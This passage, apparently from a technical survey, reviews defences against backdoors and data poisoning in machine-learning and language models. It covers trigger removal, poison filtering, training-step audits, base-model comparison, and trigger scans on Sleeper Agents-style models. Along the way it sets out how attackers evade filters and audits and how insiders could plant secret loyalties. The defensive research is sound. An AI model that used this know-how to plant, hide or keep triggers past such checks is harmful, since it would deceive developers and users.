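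The number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, and the defender needs no labelled data. However, the corrected answers can have errors about $20n$ times larger than the model's usual error, because the random points tend to lie far from $x^*$. With 100 inputs, a model that is accurate to within 0.001 on most points gives corrected answers that are accurate only to within 2. If the noise in the true labels is benign, the defender can use some trusted examples to make this factor grow like $n^{9/10}$ instead of $n$.

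For some rules on bits, the defender can clean the whole model. Every rule on bits is a weighted sum of parities, and the method applies if each parity in the sum has a weight of at least $\tau$ in absolute value. A sufficiently accurate model must then contain all of these parities with substantial weight, whatever backdoor it has. The defender finds them by querying the model on inputs he chooses, which is much easier than finding a parity from random examples. He then estimates their weights from trusted data. For the rule "both of these two bits are 1", $\tau$ is 1/2, and the theorem requires a model that errs on at most 0.17% of uniformly random inputs.

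In both cases, the corrected output is nearly the same for every accurate model the attacker might have supplied, so his choice of model gains him little or nothing. The defender never finds out whether the model had a backdoor. The table compares this setting with the detection game.

| | Detection game | Removal without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the original task? | The attacker | Nature |
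| Who chooses the input under test? | Chance | The attacker |
| Access to the model | Full description | Queries only |
| Trusted labelled data | None | Needed by some methods |
| Defender's goal | Tell whether the attacker changed this answer | Give an accurate answer that the attacker can't control |

Removal therefore works even when the attacker chooses the trigger, a case the detection game excludes, but the defender has to know what kind of rule the correct answers follow. The defence in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues instead averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input, which works only if the model is smooth enough. An attacker can defeat this averaging by corrupting all the inputs near $x^*$, whereas the linear method queries points spread over the whole space.

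Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the defender must assume something about the task. If the correct labels have no structure, querying the suspect model reveals no more than the same number of trusted examples would, so the defender might as well train a new model. Their methods cover linear functions, polynomials and certain rules on bits, all with uniformly distributed inputs. Nobody has a comparable description of how a language model should behave.

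## Can trigger behaviours be found in the training data?

A developer who has the training data can look for poisoned examples and remove them before training. Unless the trigger never appears in the data, the data must contain the examples that teach it. The developer needs a way to tell poisoned examples from ordinary ones, but doesn't need to know how a clean model would behave.

### When does a model have room for a backdoor?

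Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when poisoned data can produce a backdoor at all. The answer depends on a quantity called memorisation capacity, which also appears in Manoj's thesis *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025). Let $h^*$ be the correct classifier and $D$ the distribution of ordinary inputs. The capacity is the largest number $k$ of non-overlapping sets $X_1,\dots,X_k$ with the following property. For every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, the model class contains a classifier $h$ with

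$$h(x)=b_i \text{ for all } x\in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)=h^*(x)]=1$$

Each $X_i$ must be a set of inputs that the attacker can produce by adding a trigger. The definition therefore counts how many groups of triggered inputs the model could label in any way without making errors on ordinary inputs.

Suppose a classifier takes numbers from 0 to 1 and returns 1 for every number at or above some threshold and 0 for the rest, and the correct threshold is 0.5. If ordinary inputs occur throughout the range, any other threshold mislabels some of them, so the capacity is 0. If no ordinary input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the threshold can move within that gap without mislabelling any. An attacker who can change any input to 0.5 can then get either label for it, and the capacity is 1. It isn't 2, because no threshold gives the label 1 to a smaller number and 0 to a larger one.

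The capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, because taking one input from each of the $k$ sets gives $k$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers and inputs of limited size, each direction unused by ordinary data adds at least 1 to the capacity. This is why the one-example attack of Peinemann and colleagues works so well along such a direction.

Manoj and Blum prove that excess capacity is necessary and sufficient for a backdoor attack in their framework. Large networks can memorise thousands of unrelated examples, which suggests they have plenty of excess capacity. The theorem therefore confirms that backdoors are possible in large networks, but it does not show how hard the poisoned training data is to find.

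They also show that, under certain assumptions, filtering the poison out of a training set is equivalent to learning a classifier that resists the backdoor. A developer with a good filter can clean the data and train a resistant classifier on the rest. Conversely, a developer who has trained a resistant classifier on the poisoned data can run it on every training example and discard those whose labels it contradicts. This simple filter finds only mislabelled poison, so it would miss attacks that keep the labels consistent with the content. Where the equivalence holds, cleaning the data is no easier than learning a resistant classifier from it.

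Manoj and Blum also show that adversarial training can reveal a backdoor, again under assumptions. This method trains a classifier to give the correct label to every altered version of an example that the attacker could produce. If the poisoned examples are sevens with a bright corner pixel, labelled as ones, no classifier can fit them and also label every seven correctly when the pixel is added. A high error that training can't remove is then a sign of poison. The developer must know what kinds of change the attacker might make, and Manoj and Blum leave open how well the method works for deep networks.

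### Poison that looks like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and co-authors (2023) argue that no analysis of the data can identify a trigger without further assumptions, because a trigger can look exactly like a natural feature. For instance, roughly 250 training examples accidentally taught Tülu 3 to reject true claims about inventions. An attacker who wanted that behaviour could have written the same examples, and any detector would return the same result for both datasets because they would be identical.

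The assumption that Khaddaj and co-authors add is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is strong if adding a training example that has it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that have it. To measure this, the defender trains many models on random subsets $S$ of the data and records each model's confidence in the given label of every example $x_i$. He then fits a linear approximation:

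$$\text{confidence on } x_i \approx c_i + \sum_{j\in S} W_{ij}$$

$W_{ij}$ estimates how much training on example $j$ helps the model fit example $i$. Training on one poisoned example helps the model fit the others, because they share a pattern that predicts the attacker's label. The detector searches for the group of examples with the largest sum of $W_{ij}$ over pairs in the group and treats that group as the suspected poison.

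This mutual support also lets SGD learn a simple trigger from few examples, so an attacker who reduces it to hide the poison weakens the backdoor. But the attacker only has to reduce it below that of the strongest natural feature, which in web text could be a legal notice repeated on thousands of pages. The method also needs a very large number of training runs, which makes it impractical for language model pretraining.

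### Traces in a trained network

Detectors that train only one model need less computation. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The defender trains a model normally on the suspect data, lets the backdoor form, and then looks for differences in how the network represents clean and poisoned examples.

Spectral signatures, a method by Tran, Li and Madry (2018), does this for a classifier as follows:

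1. Train the network and take its last hidden layer's output for every training example.
2. Within each class, subtract the average output.
3. Find the direction along which the outputs in that class vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

A short calculation shows when step 3 finds the poison. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, and the trigger shifts these examples by a distance $\Delta$. This adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the direction of the shift. If the ordinary examples have variance $\sigma^2$ in their most variable direction, the poison stands out only when

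$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2 \gtrsim \sigma^2$$

With 10% poison, the shift must be about $3.3\sigma$. With 1% it must be $10\sigma$, and with 0.01% it must be $100\sigma$.

Activation clustering uses the same hidden-layer outputs. It reduces them to a few dimensions, splits each class into two clusters, and flags the class as suspicious if one cluster is much smaller than the other or the two are clearly separate. The standard clustering algorithm picks the split that most reduces the spread within the clusters. Cutting a bell-shaped cloud of clean examples in half reduces the variance by $0.64\sigma^2$, while separating the poison from the rest reduces it by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$. When the poison is so rare that the second reduction is smaller, the algorithm splits the clean examples instead, so the method misses the poison under almost the same condition.

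Qi and colleagues report that these methods weaken when the poison is rare, which agrees with the calculation. The separation also varies between datasets, and some attacks are designed to suppress it. Other detectors look for predictions that stay unusually certain when the defender disturbs the input, or for one small region that determines the prediction. Both signs can be absent when the trigger is spread over the whole image.

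Another approach uses the order in which a network learns. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, cite a 2021 method by Li and co-authors that isolates poisoned examples early in training by their loss. It works only if the trigger is easier to learn than the main task, so that the loss falls first on poisoned examples. Zhu and colleagues saw this difference in their two-branch image classifier. The method should fail when the trigger is a small parity, which networks learn late. It may also fail on language data, because networks learn standard phrases and duplicated pages quickly too. Seddik and colleagues note that the method had been studied only in traditional deep learning models.

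Qi and colleagues propose confusion training, which tests whether a network can still fit each suspect example while it is also trained on random labels. The defender needs a small set of trusted examples, for instance 250 to 2,000 for CIFAR-10. The defender gives these examples random labels and trains a network on them and the suspect data together, with a large weight on the trusted examples and a small weight on the suspect data. The random labels destroy the link between ordinary features and correct labels. None of the trusted examples contains the trigger, so the link between the trigger and the attacker's label survives. The resulting network misclassifies most clean examples but still predicts the attacker's label for most of the poisoned ones. The defender then removes the suspect examples whose labels the network predicts.

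Confusion training reportedly outperformed 14 other defences in tests against 14 attacks on image and malware data. The method doesn't rely on poisoned samples separating from clean ones by themselves, which should help against attacks that suppress this separation. It still needs a trigger that the network can learn while the random labels interfere. It also assumes a classification task, where a random label is clearly wrong. Pretraining text has no such labels, so a developer would have to decide what to randomise instead.

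### A very good filter on a very large corpus

Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents and an attacker has poisoned 250 of them, the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish. A filter flags 99% of the poisoned documents and 0.1% of the clean ones. The table shows the results of applying this filter and then a second one with the same error rates.

| Stage | Poisoned documents | Clean documents |
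|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 250 | 99,999,750 |
| Flagged by the first filter | 248 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by both filters, if their errors are independent | 245 | 100 |
| Left after deleting everything the first filter flags | 2 or 3 | 99,899,750 |

Only about one flagged document in 400 is poisoned. If a reviewer needs a minute for each, checking them all takes about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work. Even a filter this accurate would be a poor way to tell whether an attack had happened, because it would also flag about 100,000 documents in an unpoisoned corpus.

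The same filter is excellent for preventing the backdoor, though. The developer can delete everything it flags, losing 0.1% of the clean text and leaving only two or three poisoned documents. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, even 100 poisoned documents were not enough to create a backdoor. The attacker would need to plant 25,000 to have 250 left after filtering.

A recall of 99% (the share of poisoned documents that the filter flags) is hard to reach against an attacker who adapts. An attacker who can run the filter can rewrite each document until it passes, so recall measured on old attacks is a poor guide to recall on new ones. If recall drops to 50%, the attacker needs only 500 documents to get 250 through. A second filter that looks for the same oddities helps much less than the table suggests, because the two filters will tend to make the same mistakes.

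How easily poisoned data can be found depends on what the attacker wants to teach the model. A document that turns into gibberish should be easy to find by its perplexity, as Bouaziz and colleagues' optimised texts were. The declarations that worked best in Hu and colleagues' agent experiments were ordinary prose, so perplexity alone is unlikely to detect them. A filter that checks examples one at a time would find nothing in the context-confusion data.

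### Did the developer train on the data he declared?

Cleaning the training data doesn't remove poison that someone adds afterwards. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes the risk that someone uses poisoning to give an advanced AI system a secret loyalty and then seizes power with its help. A person inside the company developing the system could add the poison after the official data had passed every check.

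Seddik and colleagues propose a protocol called Proof-of-Training-Steps (PoTS) for catching such a person. The trainer performs one update, then gives the auditor the new weights and the batch, settings and random seeds he says he used. The auditor repeats the update from the same earlier weights, but only for the last layer or last few layers. She rejects the update if her result differs from the trainer's by more than the usual variation between runs.

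Checking only the last layers works for a single training step because all gradients in that step are computed at the same starting weights, so the last layers get the same update whether or not the earlier layers change. Over several steps, changes in the earlier layers affect the input to the last layers, which changes their updates. Detection did become less reliable when the auditor checked several steps at once.

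The tests used four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. In most of them, checking the last layer alone revealed a batch in which 10% of the examples were secretly poisoned. For Llama-3.2-1B, the poisoning was detectable only when it affected 50% of the examples or when the check covered a few more layers. The check was up to three times faster than the training step. Poisoned steps that the trainer left out of the report were even easier to detect.

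These attacks were crude because the backdoor had to form within very few steps. With 25% poison, the models refused 69% to 88% of harmless requests with the trigger, but also 15% to 46% without it. An attacker who spread 250 documents over a whole pretraining run would leave most batches untouched and put very little poison in the others. Seddik and colleagues did not test poison levels below 10% of a batch. Their method also needs identical hardware on both sides.

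PoTS shows only that the declared batch produces the reported weights. If the declared batch contains poison that nobody has recognised, the update passes. It also passes if the trainer chose the random seeds with a hidden purpose, as in the attack of Goldwasser and colleagues. Similarly, cryptographic hashes let a developer confirm that a web page hasn't changed since someone first indexed it, but not that it was clean at that time.

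### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Users of published models usually can't examine the training data. If a model was fine-tuned, though, they can often get the base model and look for what fine-tuning changed. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this comparison to find poisoning triggered by a task rather than a phrase. For example, a model might mention Guatemala whenever someone asks it for a short verse.

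The auditor needs a list of candidate tasks, and the study used 141. For each task, both models read the same prompts and continuations, and the auditor compares the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that they give to the next token. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero when the models agree and largest when their predictions don't overlap. The auditor keeps the three tasks with the highest averages, samples 90 responses to each task from both models, and looks for a string that the base model never produces. If such a string appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, the auditor reports poisoning.

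In the main test, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 108 copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit identified the right task for 56 of them, but the attack had only a weak effect on many of the models it missed. Among the 53 models that produced the attacker's content in at least 60% of responses, it identified the right task for 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

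The method also missed two models that kept writing about birds, because the base model mentions birds in its verses too. Attacks that used a different member of a category each time, such as a different country, were harder to detect because no single string recurred often enough. More varied fine-tuning data also made the poison harder to detect. When Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the models with ordinary examples from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the number of correct reports fell from eight to at most two. Keeping ten candidate tasks instead of three raised the number back to eight but took about three times as much computation.

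The auditor has to choose a shortlist of tasks, because testing every task works poorly. When the researchers tested all 141 tasks on every model, the audit flagged 21 of the 30 clean models as poisoned and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. With that many tasks, harmless phrases from ordinary fine-tuning often recur in at least one of them. The audit did just as badly when the shortlist omitted the target task, declaring 100 of the 108 poisoned models clean.

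### Recovering the poison from the model's memory

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) scan a language model for hidden triggers without needing its training data, the base model or a list of possible triggers. They rely on the observations that poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned training examples and that a trigger changes the model's internal activity in recognisable ways.

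The scan first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, often repeating one from its training data. The scan repeats this with 510 different sampling settings and collects the strings that recur most often.

Next, the scan cuts these strings into short candidates and puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions. A good candidate makes the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. It also receives little attention from the words of the question, so the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest. The scan combines these three signs into one score and tests the ten highest-scoring candidates.

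For the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, the scan found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scan with a 21% false-alarm rate would also flag none about one time in twenty. On a harder task, where the trigger makes the model write insecure code, it detected five of six models.

The scan doesn't need the exact trigger, because many of these backdoors respond to fragments. In the smallest model, a single fragment set off the behaviour about half the time. Such a model has learned a broader rule than the attacker intended, which helps the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could remove this advantage with extra training on inputs that nearly match the trigger.

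The conditions also favoured the scan because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and all of these began with the trigger. A model that had learned only how its training prompts usually begin would therefore often write the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs for the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor and in 42% to 51% for the insecure-code one, depending on the base model. If the models wrote the trigger mostly because it was a common opening, and the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the examples, the trigger would appear in the 510 samples about once in every two scans. The study's embedding comparisons suggest that the models also memorise whole poisoned examples, so recovery might be better than that. Nobody has tested the scan on a backdoor planted with a few hundred pretraining documents.

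The final step also requires some idea of what the bad behaviour is. For the first task, the researchers checked whether a candidate made all answers alike, and for the second they ran a security scanner on the generated code. Detecting a subtle political bias would require a different test.

### Searching for a trigger by trial

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, each with 1 to 70 billion weights, to test how well a defender can recover a trigger. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

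The simplest method worked best. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one. They produced other strings that caused the same behaviour, much like ordinary jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safety training).

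The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves, so the experiment shows that a defender can recognise a trigger after trying it. It doesn't show whether the defender would think to try it. Recognition also failed when a model was easy to manipulate in general. In one version of Qwen3-4B that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates produced the wrong label, so ranking first was not evidence that a string was the trigger. In other models, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th because many other strings worked better.

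Hughes and colleagues found a possible way to separate triggers from jailbreaks. They take an internal signal for the behaviour, such as the one that accompanies a refusal, and measure how strongly a small change in the input alters that signal's dependence on the weights. For a candidate $c$, they compute

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\text{this sensitivity with } c}{\text{the same sensitivity without } c}$$

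Discarding successful strings with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the paper's description of the method sets the cutoff at 0.70, so the result needs to be tested on new models with a cutoff fixed in advance.

Some triggers were broader than a single string. One model learned from phrases such as "POTUS Joe" to misbehave when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden. It also misbehaved in up to 97% of tests that named Donald Trump or Barack Obama. A defender could discover such a backdoor through a name the attacker never used, but might then misjudge the trigger.

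Testing candidates one at a time fails when the backdoor requires several phrases together, as in rule B. If the model has learned the rule properly, each phrase alone produces normal behaviour and a normal score. The defender would have to test combinations, and 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs and about $8\times10^{21}$ sequences of five. At 150 prompts per candidate, testing tokens individually takes 3.6 million runs of the model, and testing all the pairs takes 86 billion.
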